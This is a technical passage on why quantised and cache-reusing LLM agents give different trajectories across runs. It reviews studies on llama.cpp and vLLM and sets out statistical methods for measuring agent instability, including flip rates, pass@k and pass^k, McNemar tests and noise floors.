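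Outcomes behave differently because an agent can reach the same result by many routes. Suppose a changed action sends the agent down a new route with the same chance of success, $p$, as the old one. For any $p$, a share $p(1-p)$ of runs then change from failure to success, and an equal share change from success to failure. Lyu and colleagues' results at 4 bits look much like this. When they replayed 39 of their outcome flips with a different model as the customer, only 7 kept their direction, 6 reversed and 26 disappeared. The new customer model also used random sampling, so the replay doesn't isolate one cause, but it suggests that few of the flips were consistent effects of the agent's decision.

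A 4-bit agent can therefore show both patterns at once. It makes a mistake more often than the original if the original already made it often and the choice was close. Some tasks also go from failure to success and others from success to failure, as long as the agent can recover from errors and its overall ability is intact. Losses outweigh gains once quantisation damages that ability, as it did at 2 bits. Jang and colleagues project that losses will also outweigh gains when a task allows only one or two errors.

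## Does quantisation make an agent more sensitive to numerical noise?

Quantisation makes an agent more sensitive to numerical noise on at least one widely used serving program. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (IEEE Access), Aditi Patodiya ran the same agent tasks with and without prefix reuse. Prefix reuse changed the agent's trajectory in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. The increase seems to come from the code that multiplies the quantised weights rather than from the rounded weights themselves, so it may not occur on other serving programs.

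### Reading the cache or recomputing it

Engineers usually assume that reusing a prefix saves time without affecting the answer. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) gives the standard argument. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so stored keys and values should equal recomputed ones, and greedy decoding with deterministic kernels should produce the same text.

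The argument doesn't account for kernels that are deterministic but not batch-invariant. The server generates a tool call one token at a time but recomputes it as part of a longer prompt, so with such a kernel the two sets of keys and values can differ in the last digits.

Patodiya measured how often such differences change an agent's output in 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which an agent handles several user turns by calling simulated tools. An episode took about ten requests to the model. Decoding was greedy and the server handled one request at a time, so neither sampling nor other users' requests could affect the results. The KV cache stayed in 16 bits even when the weights were quantised.

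The study tested ten combinations of model, weight format and serving program, running each twice with prefix reuse and twice without. The repeated runs without prefix reuse matched exactly over 277,280 tokens, so any differences with it must come from the reuse.

These runs allow two comparisons. Path divergence is the share of episodes that differ between a run that reads the cache and one that recomputes everything. Run-to-run divergence is the share that differ between two runs of the same workload with prefix reuse on.

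### From 16 bits to 3 bits

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. The contents of the cache at the start of an episode depend on the previous episode, so Patodiya ran the 80 episodes in ten random orders, starting a fresh server for each order. The table shows path divergence.

| Weights | Average over ten orders | Range | Increase over 16 bits, in points (95% interval) |
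|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 37.4% | 35.0–40.0% | |
| 8 bits | 59.5% | 57.5–61.3% | 22.1 (9.9 to 34.4) |
| 4 bits | 82.5% | 80.0–85.0% | 45.1 (34.9 to 55.6) |
| 3 bits | 77.1% | 72.5–81.2% | 39.8 (26.9 to 52.1) |

The rise stopped at 4 bits. The 3-bit version diverged less often than the 4-bit version in all ten orders, by 5.4 points on average. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.6 to 5.0, so a different set of episodes could reverse the ranking.

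An episode counts as divergent if even a single token differs, so these figures include harmless changes of wording. The first difference usually came within the first four requests, so it could affect several later ones.

The 16-bit model is much less sensitive to numerical noise than its quantised versions when it answers single requests. On GSM8K, where the model answers each mathematics problem in one reply, prefix reuse changed the text of 3.5% of the 16-bit model's answers and 41.5% to 48.0% of the quantised versions' answers.

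### Closer ties or larger errors?

Quantisation could cause more flips by creating more near-ties, or by making prefix reuse shift the margins more. Patodiya recorded the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at every position, which is enough to measure both.

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a margin below 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Median change in the margin from prefix reuse | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

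Near-ties were about 1.2 times as common at 3 bits as at 16, but the interval of 0.9 to 1.7 is consistent with no increase. The average change in the margin was 4.9 times as large (interval 4.4 to 5.4), and it was largest at 4 bits, the format that diverged most.

Larger changes can reverse larger margins. In the 4-bit version, 19 of the 42 tokens with a margin below 0.1 flipped, as did 22 of the 90 with margins between 0.1 and 0.3, and 20 of the 246 between 0.3 and 1. None of the 8,038 tokens with a margin above 3 flipped.

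The earlier formula for the flip rate, $\rho\,|\Delta|/2$, allows a rough check. If 0.6% of tokens have a margin below 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.06. With the median changes from the table, the formula predicts flips on 0.084% of tokens at 16 bits and 0.48% at 4 bits. Episodes averaged about 313 tokens, so about 23% of 16-bit episodes and 78% of 4-bit episodes should contain a flip. Both predictions are below the measured 37.4% and 82.5%, partly because a median gives little weight to the largest changes, but they reproduce most of the increase without assuming any extra near-ties.

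### Rounded weights or quantised kernels?

Patodiya then expanded the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file. A weight that quantisation had rounded from 0.234 to 0.2 would stay at about 0.2, but llama.cpp would multiply it with its ordinary 16-bit kernels. Over four episode orders, path divergence was 33.4% with the expanded file, 37.5% with the original 16-bit model and 81.9% with the 4-bit model. The first two did not differ significantly, but the interval for their difference (−17.8 to 9.7 points) is too wide to show that they are equal.

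Rounding the weights did change the agent's behaviour. Even without prefix reuse, the expanded version's trajectory differed from the original model's in 77 of 80 episodes. But most of the quantised agent's extra sensitivity to the cache came from the kernels.

On the GPU in this study, llama.cpp's kernels for quantised weights work differently from its 16-bit kernels, which could explain this. They round the activations (the intermediate values that the weights multiply) to 8 bits before multiplying, which can amplify small differences. llama.cpp also uses one quantised kernel for up to eight tokens and another for longer inputs. The study didn't separate the effect of rounding from that of switching kernels.

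Rounding activations to 8 bits seems to make a model's answers depend on batching. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights in two formats. LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, while NF4 stores the weights in 4 bits but leaves the activations in 16. Only the LLM.int8() answers depended on which questions shared a batch, even though NF4 uses fewer bits per weight. In each of six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many LLM.int8() answers as moving from 16 bits to LLM.int8() had. The dependence disappeared when Abbas and colleagues kept the activations in 16 bits. They didn't test agents or prefix reuse.

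Some software makes the problem worse by choosing one step size for a whole batch. Suppose the largest value in a batch is 12.7, which gives a step of 0.1 with 127 steps on each side of zero. A value of 0.33 then rounds to 0.3. If another user's text produces a value of 25.4, the step doubles to 0.2 and 0.33 rounds to 0.4. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that this kind of 8-bit rounding let other texts in the batch change a GPT-2 classifier's labels on an ordinary processor. Fixing the step size in advance prevents this.

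### Can quantised arithmetic be more repeatable?

Integer arithmetic can remove one source of noise. Sums of 8-bit integers are exact as long as the total fits in 32 bits, so the order of addition doesn't matter. But the software still multiplies each total by scale factors to convert it back, and Chen (2026) found in *The Integer Alibi* that this step is enough to change the text. Two vLLM kernels ran the same 8-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts, and their outputs differed on every prompt. When both kernels multiplied identical inputs, their results never differed by more than one BF16 step.

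Chen also compared processing the same text as a prompt with generating it one token at a time, which is similar to comparing recomputing with caching. With one kernel throughout, 8.6% of token choices differed. After Chen rounded the weights' scale factors to powers of two, which makes multiplying by them exact, 2.9% differed. Rounding in the quantised layers therefore probably caused many of the differences. However, Chen had no 16-bit model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that quantisation increased the total.

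FP8 sums are not exact, so different kernels can produce different results. In Chen's tests of single matrix multiplications, two FP8 kernels disagreed on 8.2% of results when each sum had 512 terms and on 52.7% when it had 32,768. Two 8-bit integer kernels disagreed on only a few results per million, with no detectable increase for longer sums. Formats with the same number of bits can therefore add very different amounts of noise.

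*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that quantised code models often tolerated random noise in their weights as well as the originals or better. The experiment added noise to the weights and measured how many programs still passed their tests. It didn't change the order of arithmetic or count changed tokens, so it doesn't directly contradict the llama.cpp result. It is also compatible with the expanded-file test, where the rounded weights alone caused no detectable increase in path divergence.

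### Runs that depend on earlier requests

Besides ordinary prefix reuse, llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores the states of whole conversations and looks for the one that best matches a new prompt. Patodiya ran the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B workload twice in a row with prefix reuse. The two runs differed in 31 of the 80 episodes with the second cache on, but in only 1 with it off. That was the first episode, which started from an empty cache in the first run and from leftover contents in the second.

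The effect depends on what the server has processed before. In five other episode orders, run-to-run divergence with the second cache on ranged from 20.0% to 28.7%. In the original order, it rose from 38.8% to 77.5% when the server did a complete run without prefix reuse between the two runs being compared. With the second cache off, the extra run made no difference.

Patodiya also controlled the cache state directly. The server answered each of 100 GSM8K questions twice by recomputing the prompt and twice from the cache, with the cache in the same state for both repeats. Every repeat matched over twelve sessions, three for each weight format, so the server was deterministic given the request and the cache state. But a user can't send the cache state with the request, and the cached and recomputed answers differed on 2 of the 100 questions at 16 bits, 43 at both 8 and 4 bits, and 60 at 3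 bits. The 3-bit version diverged most here, unlike in the agent experiment.

*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) shows that differences in cached values can make a model's outputs diverge. A 14-billion-weight model in BF16 began reasoning about 200 difficult science questions, then continued from a fixed point with either its original cache or a recomputed one. The continuations differed on 166 questions, with the first difference typically 88 tokens after that point. In FP32, none differed. Lorup then swapped the two caches in 24 of the diverging cases, and every continuation matched the one previously produced with the cache it received. The same happened in all 43 diverging cases with a later version of the model.

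Du and colleagues swapped caches between BF16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama. The next token matched the run that supplied the cache in only 47.5% of cases in one direction and 35.6% in the other. This is a different test, because the two runs also used different number formats for the rest of the arithmetic.

### Resetting or disabling the cache

Reducing run-to-run divergence on a private server can add little time. In Patodiya's tests, turning off llama.cpp's second cache raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, while turning off prefix reuse raised it to 0.871. Restarting the server before each run also clears the cache, and took 2.2 seconds. On vLLM, repeated runs of Qwen2.5-7B matched on all 80 episodes when each run started on a fresh server, but differed on 7 in one session and 22 in another when both runs used the same server.

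On a shared server, requests from other users also change the cache. Patodiya imitated a reset between users by overwriting the cache with a fixed dummy prompt before every episode. The trajectories then matched token for token across three episode orders. Patodiya didn't measure the overhead of doing this on a busy service.

Neither remedy removes path divergence, which was still 40.0% at 16 bits and 80.0% at 4 bits with the dummy prompt. Removing it requires either turning off prefix reuse or using kernels that give the same result for cached and recomputed text. Deterministic modes are meant to do this, but they need testing with the model in question. Lorup found that, with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, adding a second copy of a prompt to the batch changed the output on 3 of 10 prompts, although the model was on vLLM's list of tested models. Running the expanded 4-bit weights through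 16-bit kernels removes most of the extra divergence but gives up the memory saving.

Developers can at least log how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, which helps explain a failure that doesn't recur. llama.cpp reports this number with every response, but the version of vLLM in the study left the field empty even when the cache was working.

### Different answers, similar accuracy

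Patodiya found no clear sign that cached answers were more or less accurate than recomputed ones. Across 1,300 comparisons on GSM8K, prefix reuse changed whether the answer was correct in 20 cases. The cached answer was correct in 13 of these and the recomputed answer in 7, a net gain of 0.46 percentage points from caching (interval −0.15 to 1.15). In the largest test, which used 500 questions and 4-bit weights, the text differed on 45.4% of questions, but correctness differed on 2.4%.

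The first scoring program rejected correct answers in unexpected formats, which inflated the number of outcome flips about fourfold. Patodiya corrected this by rescoring the stored answers.

The agent episodes can't show whether prefix reuse affects success, because the models completed only 1.2% to 18.8% of them. In 12 cases only the cached run succeeded, and in 7 only the recomputed run did.

Lorup's results also show changes in both directions. Correctness changed on 20 of the 200 science questions, but the number correct rose only from 93 with the original cache to 95 with the recomputed one.

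By contrast, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that FP16 models scored higher on GSM8K with a KV cache than without one in eight of nine conditions. But accuracy was below 7% in every condition, and a limit of 128 tokens may have cut off some answers. They also counted five runs of each question as separate observations. Those runs should be identical under greedy decoding, so the significance tests overstate the evidence in the greedy conditions. The result is weak evidence that caching improves accuracy in general.

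### Other programs, larger models and smaller caches

Path divergence also occurs on vLLM, where prefix reuse changed 62.5% of Patodiya's episodes with Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, both in BF16. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prefix reuse in vLLM changed the text for 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families. An unquantised model on vLLM can therefore diverge more often than the 16-bit model did on llama.cpp. BF16's coarser rounding may be one reason, but the two programs also differ in other ways.

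The evidence that quantisation makes agents diverge more comes only from llama.cpp. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern there, diverging in 55.0% of episodes at 8 bits, 70.0% at 4 bits and 68.8% at 3 bits, but it was tested in a single episode order and without a 16-bit baseline. Qwen2.5-14B at 4 bits diverged in 91.2% of episodes, also without a baseline. All the tests ran on one type of consumer GPU.

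Studies of quantised KV caches have so far mainly reported scores. In *UltraQuant* (2026), a coding agent based on MiniMax M2.5, run with prefix reuse on, solved 62 of 100 tasks with a BF16 cache, 62 with an FP8 cache and 59 with a 4-bit cache. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) found no difference in score or perplexity beyond run-to-run noise in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Such scores could stay about the same even if most trajectories changed. No published experiment seems to have compared cached agent runs with recomputed ones for FP8 weights, a quantised KV cache or a model much larger than 14 billion weights.

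## How can this instability be measured?

An experimenter can find out why two runs of an agent differ by changing one possible cause at a time and keeping the rest fixed. Patodiya could attribute changed trajectories to prefix reuse because repeated runs without it had matched exactly. Without such repeated runs, an experimenter can't distinguish the effect of prefix reuse or quantisation from variation that was already there.

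### One change at a time

| Step | What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact repeats | nothing | everything | an uncontrolled source of variation remains |
| 2. Serving state | one item, such as batch size, GPU count or cache contents | model version, greedy decoding | numerical noise changes the result |
| 3. Quantised version | the model file | serving state, greedy decoding | the version changes the result |
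| 4. Sampling seed | the seed, at the temperature used in practice | model version, serving state | sampling changes the result |

If exact repeats match, steps 2 and 3 need only one run per condition, because a second run would be a copy of the first. If they don't match, the experimenter has to find the cause or run enough repeats to measure the variation.

Changing the model file often changes the GPU kernels too, so step 3 can mix the effect of rounded weights with that of different kernels. Expanding the quantised weights into a 16-bit file, as Patodiya did, separates the two effects. Repeating step 2 with each version also shows whether quantisation makes the agent more sensitive to the serving state.

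*Same Patient, Different Order*, the study of clinical agents, shows why the first two steps belong together. Before testing any agents, the researchers sent 20 identical calls to their server for each of 18 combinations of model, decoding settings and prompt. Each of the 12 greedy combinations returned the same text all 20 times. When the researchers sent one to three other requests alongside each call, 4 of the 12 returned more than one text. The repeats on a quiet server showed that the software was deterministic, but not that its answers would stay the same on a busy one.

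### Records, tools and simulated users

For each run, the experimenter should record:

- the model file's checksum, quantisation method, bit width and calibration data
- the serving program and its version, the kernels, the number formats of the activations and the cache, and the type and number of GPUs
- the exact input tokens of every request, its sampling settings and seed, how many tokens came from the cache, and which other requests shared the batch
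- the output tokens, with the log-probabilities of the leading candidates
- every tool call and result in its original form, the final state of the environment, and the reason the run ended.

A model's name alone doesn't identify the build being tested. The clinical study ran models locally with the program Ollama, and warns that leaving the quantisation suffix off the name downloads a different build.

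Tools should return the same result for the same call in the same state. This requires resetting files and databases before each run, giving the agent a fixed clock, and limiting runs by the number of steps instead of by time, so that a slow server can't end one early. A simulated user is harder to keep consistent, because replaying recorded replies works only until the agent asks a different question. Lyu and colleagues used a language model as the customer, with greedy decoding and the same batch-invariant set-up, so the same conversation always got the same reply. They also tested this arrangement when they restarted runs from saved points without changing anything, and on the further telecom tasks all 1,202 restarts ended as before.

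Simplifying the environment can remove feedback that a real one would give. MedAgentBench, the benchmark in the clinical study, never carries out an agent's orders, so its records need no resetting. It reports success for any order its software can read. The researchers sent the same order to two addresses that agents had used on the actual record server, which accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. The benchmark would have reported success both times, so the agent would have had no reason to correct the address.

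### Comparing tokens

The flip rate and total variation compare two versions on identical text. Storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of space, but storing only the most probable tokens works nearly as well. Felicio kept the top 64 and combined the rest into one category. Total variation was typically only 0.1% larger when calculated over the full vocabulary.

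The divergence point is measured by comparing pairs of runs in which the model generates its own text. Ten runs of a task give 45 pairs. Some pairs may never diverge, so a median divergence point should be reported with the share of identical pairs. If nine runs are identical and the tenth differs from them at token 50, the median for diverging pairs is 50, even though 36 of the 45 pairs are identical. The measure also requires the agent program to keep the whole conversation. Bjarnason and colleagues chose programs that never shorten or summarise earlier messages, because doing so would prevent token positions from matching across runs.

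None of these measures shows whether the agent acted differently. Yagubyan found that even when agents had called the same tools in the same order, fewer than 5% of their written answers matched exactly.

### Comparing actions

The simplest way to measure a change in action is to find the first tool call that differs between two runs. Software should normalise the calls before comparing them, removing differences that can't affect what the tool does, such as the order of arguments. Calls with `days: 30` and `days: 90` would still count as different. Lyu and colleagues counted two actions as different if the kind of action, the tool or the normalised arguments differed.

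The normalisation rules can change the result considerably, so the experimenter should write them before looking at the data. In the clinical study, two referrals had the same procedure code but different labels, "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral". The researchers ignored such differences. Under one set of conditions, counting them would have raised the number of tasks with different clinical content from 0 to 10 out of 21.

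The study, published in September 2026, tested two small open models with 4-bit weights on 50 tasks. Each model ran every task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total. Some tasks always require an order, such as a referral, and others require one only if a patient's test results call for it. The second row of the table gives the number of tasks on which the agent issued an order in at least one run, and the later rows cover only those tasks.

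| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tasks with an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing from some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different clinical content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Benchmark's pass or fail changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
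| Chance that two runs' orders differ | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. In one run, it entered "118/77" under the code for the upper number. In two others, it used the code for the lower number, entering 118 in one and 77 in the other.

The benchmark's score did not reflect many of these differences. For Llama at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed on 43 tasks, but all five runs failed on 22 of those, so they received the same score.

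The researchers also reran Qwen with 8-bit weights at a temperature of 0.7. All ten tasks whose orders had differed at 4 bits differed again at 8 bits, but orders no longer went to different addresses, and the number of tasks with an order missing from some runs rose from 4 to 12. Because sampling was on, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantisation. It does show why one overall rate isn't enough, since the type of error changed while the rate hardly moved.

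The last row of the table is the easiest to compare with other studies. The other rows count a task if its runs differed at least once, which becomes more likely with every extra run. In the log-cleaning example, where 94% of runs archive the files and 6% delete them, five runs have a 27% chance of including both results and ten runs have a 46% chance. The chance that two randomly chosen runs differ is about 11% regardless of the number of runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* counts the distinct action sequences in repeated runs of a task, and this kind of count also grows with the number of runs. Its averages range from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

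### Labelling interpretations

To measure a change in task interpretation, someone has to read the runs and label what the agent took the instruction to mean. The experimenter first lists the plausible readings and the result that would complete the task under each. For "clean up the old logs", the files could end up archived, deleted, or compressed in place. Two more labels, "asked the user" and "unclear", cover runs that don't clearly fit one of the readings.

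The labellers should see the transcripts in random order, without knowing which model version or serving state produced them. Otherwise, someone who expects the 4-bit version to misread instructions may label its unclear cases as misreadings. Labelling the agent's first plan separately from its final action also shows in how many runs the agent's reading of the instructions changed.

If $n_r$ of the $n$ runs have reading $r$, the chance that two different runs disagree is

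$$D = 1 - \sum_r \frac{n_r(n_r-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of ten runs archive the files, three delete them and one compresses them in place. The probability that two runs agree is (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 0.40, so $D$ is 0.60.

The same calculation can compare two versions of a model. If the original and the quantised version each archive the files in half their runs, a run of one disagrees with a run of the other 50% of the time. But two runs of the same version also disagree 50% of the time, so quantisation hasn't changed how often the model archives the files. Subtracting the average disagreement within versions from the disagreement between them accounts for this, and gives zero here. If the original deletes the files in 6% of runs and the quantised version in 90%, disagreement is 85.2% between versions and averages 14.6% within them, a difference of 70.6 percentage points.

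Labelling mistakes also look like instability. If every run has the same correct label but a labeller picks the wrong one of two labels 5% of the time, two runs will appear to disagree 9.5% of the time. Having two people label the same runs independently, and repeating some transcripts without telling them, gives an estimate of this error. Most of the apparent changes in Kadadekar's refusal tests were scoring errors, which suggests that automatic labels need the same check.

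### Success at least once and success every time

Two common measures describe outcomes over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent succeeded in $c$ of $m$ runs of a task, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

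where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $m$. With 7 successes in 10 runs, there are 45 possible pairs of runs. Both runs fail in 3 of the pairs and both succeed in 21, so pass@2 is 42/45, or 0.93, and pass^2 is 21/45, or 0.47. The gap between them is the share of pairs with one success and one failure.

A benchmark score is an average over tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run at its usual temperature. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Pass@k is the relevant measure if the user can pick out a correct result, as with code that has good tests. Pass^k matters more for an agent that gets only one attempt at each of many similar tasks and can't undo its mistakes.

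A small gap between the two measures can mean that the agent always fails. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* looked at 61 combinations of a model and a hard task on which the runs followed at most two different action sequences. In 52 of them, the scoring program marked the answer wrong, and according to the paper, about 70% of those were genuine errors.

### Rescued and spoiled tasks

To compare two versions, the experimenter runs both on the same tasks and counts each combination of outcomes. Here is an invented result for 100 tasks:

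| | Quantised version succeeds | Quantised version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original succeeds** | 50 | 10 |
| **Original fails** | 12 | 28 |

The original model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the quantised version solves 62. The quantised version solves 12 tasks that the original fails, but fails 10 that the original solves, so turnover is 22% and the net gain is 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether such a net gain could be chance. It ignores the 78 tasks on which the versions agree. If neither version is better, each of the other 22 is equally likely to be a rescue or a loss, like 22 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 in either direction is

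$$p = 1 - \binom{22}{11}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.83$$

The 2-point gain has an approximate 95% interval of −7 to 11 points, so it is no evidence that the quantised version is better.

The flat score also doesn't show that the versions behave alike. McNemar's test compares the number of rescues with the number of losses, so it would also detect no difference if all 100 outcomes had flipped, with 50 rescues and 50 losses.

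In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of the test, which checks only for losses, to Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. The original model ran in BF16 on eight H100 GPUs.

| What changed | Change in accuracy, in points | Outcomes that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | +0.02 | 1.31% |
| One GPU instead of eight | +0.01 | 2.40% |
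| A100 GPUs | +0.14 | 2.73% |
| FP8 version | +0.04 | 8.71% |
| FP8 cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.03% |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.63% |

The FP8 version and the FP8 cache flipped almost the same share of outcomes, but only the cache significantly lowered accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the number of flips is a poor sign of damage, and criticise Dutta and colleagues for using it that way without checking how many flips a plain rerun produces. They are right about judging whether a model got worse, but the number of flips still matters to an operator who needs the same answers after an upgrade, and the rerun provides a baseline for it. The FP8 version flipped nearly seven times as many outcomes as the rerun, with no loss of accuracy.

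The test also exposed what looks like a software bug. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 39 points below the original in vLLM, but a spot check in another program showed a much smaller drop. Anyone who had tested only in vLLM might have blamed the 4-bit weights.

### A noise floor from identical repeats

The rerun measures a noise floor, the variation that appears when nothing of interest has changed. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, used one for a different purpose, to test whether models treat people differently according to the race and gender their names suggest. They gave four models identical profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients under six groups of names. They also sent the same profile under the same name two or three times to see how much the scores varied without any change in the input. The benchmark, released in June 2026, covers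 7,909 decisions.

An early draft of the study compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the six groups with the gap between two identical calls. The first was about 2.4 times as large, which looked like discrimination. But six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. If $R_k$ is the range of $k$ values drawn from the same normal distribution, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_6]}{\mathbb{E}[R_2]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

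so nearly all of the apparent effect came from comparing six values with two. For yes-or-no decisions, the chance that $k$ independent runs aren't unanimous is $1-\pi^k-(1-\pi)^k$, where $\pi$ is the chance of a yes. With $\pi$ at 10%, this is 18% for two runs and 47% for six.

The same mistake is easy to make with numerical noise. For example, Yuan and colleagues measured the share of questions whose answers diverged across 12 set-ups. That figure can't be compared directly with the share of answers that differ between an original model and one quantised version, because 12 responses have many more chances to differ than two.

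Morla and colleagues corrected the error by using the repeated calls to calculate how far six scores would spread by chance. With the two-call floor, 32 of 40 combinations of model, field and prompt appeared to exceed the noise, but only 10 did with the corrected floor. Most of those 10 came from an open Llama model at temperature zero. Its repeated scores hardly varied, so the floor was close to zero and the ratio was unreliable.

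Experiments with greedy decoding on a quiet server often have this problem. When exact repeats always match, the noise floor is zero, and any difference between two versions exceeds it. To learn whether quantisation changes an agent more than ordinary server noise does, the experimenter should instead use the floor from step 2, measured by running the original under several serving states.

Spread can also miss a small shift that always goes in the same direction. To detect such shifts, Morla and colleagues used a randomisation test, which shuffles the group labels within each profile many times and checks how often the shuffled data give average differences as large as the real ones. In four of the 34 combinations in the main analysis, all of them hiring comparisons, the difference was significant even though the spread didn't exceed the noise floor. Names suggesting white men scored lowest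 in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. With only five names per group, the study can't separate the effect of the group from that of individual names. The same test works for quantisation, with the model versions as the labels.

### Estimating bias and variance from a few runs

The formulas for bias and variance use an agent's true success rate $p$, but an experiment gives only an estimate, $\hat p = c/m$. Putting $\hat p$ straight into the formula for bias squared makes it too large on average, because the error in the estimate gets squared as well:

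$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\hat p)^2\big] = (1-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

If the true rate is 50%, bias squared is 0.25, but with two runs the uncorrected estimate averages 0.375. Subtracting an estimate of the extra term removes the error:

$$\widehat{\text{bias}^2} = (1-\hat p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m-1}, \qquad \widehat{\text{variance}} = \frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

With 7 successes in 10 runs, the corrected bias squared is 0.09 − 0.023 = 0.067 and the variance is 0.233, which add up to the observed error rate of 0.30. The corrected bias squared also equals 1 − pass@2, the chance that two different runs both fail. Both formulas divide by $m-1$, where $m$ is the number of runs per task, so a single run of each task can't separate bias from variance.

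Separating the serving state from the sampling seed takes several seeds in each of several serving states. Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times in each of four serving states and succeeds 9, 7, 8 and 6 times. Success seems to depend on the server, with rates from 60% to 90%. But sampling would also make the four rates differ, so the experimenter subtracts its contribution:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{serving}} = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_s) - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{R}$$

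Here $\hat p_s$ is the success rate in serving state $s$, $R$ is the number of runs in each state, and $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is the average variance within a state. The four success rates have a variance of 0.017. The average variance within a state is 0.194, which alone would give ten-run success rates a variance of 0.019. The estimated variance due to the serving state is therefore slightly below zero.

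A true variance can't be negative, so Morla and colleagues report negative estimates as zero. If there are many tasks, the experimenter should average the estimates first and apply this rule only to the average, because setting each negative estimate to zero while keeping the positive ones would make the average too high.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two ways to estimate the overall variation between runs of a benchmark. The first takes the variance of the total scores across several runs. The second calculates the variance on each question and averages the results. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the first method's estimates had about 500 times the variance of the second's.

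The second method assumes that each question varies independently. Using a different seed for each question satisfies this assumption, but a change of GPU could shift every question in a run at once. The variance of the total scores would include that shared shift, but the average over questions would not. An experimenter who suspects a shared shift should calculate both.

### How many runs, and how many tasks?

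Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of a full benchmark each of two agents needs to reveal a difference between them. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, the number needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ is about

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a real difference of 2 points between two agents requires 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point requires 36. These numbers of runs give an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level.

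More runs make the result more certain only for the tasks in the benchmark. Wang points out that another, equally good set of tasks would give a different score, and that repeating the same tasks can't reduce this uncertainty. With $N$ tasks and $K$ runs of each version on every task, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{N}}$$

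In the example with 12 rescued and 10 spoiled tasks, the total variance of the difference is about 0.22. Suppose 0.20 of it comes from variation between runs and 0.02 from real differences between tasks. With one run per version on each task, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. Ten runs reduce it to 2.0, but more runs can never reduce it below 1.4. Running each version once on 1,000 tasks takes as many runs as running it ten times on 100 tasks, and gives a standard error of 1.5. For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks therefore gives a more precise comparison of average scores, but measuring instability requires repeated runs on the same tasks.

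High turnover also makes a small net gain harder to detect. With one run per task, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4,300 tasks if turnover is 22% and about 980 if it is 5%.

Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose outcome never changed. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by an FP8 cache. Testing only the remaining questions makes it faster to check whether a new version is worse, but turnover will be much higher than on the full test.

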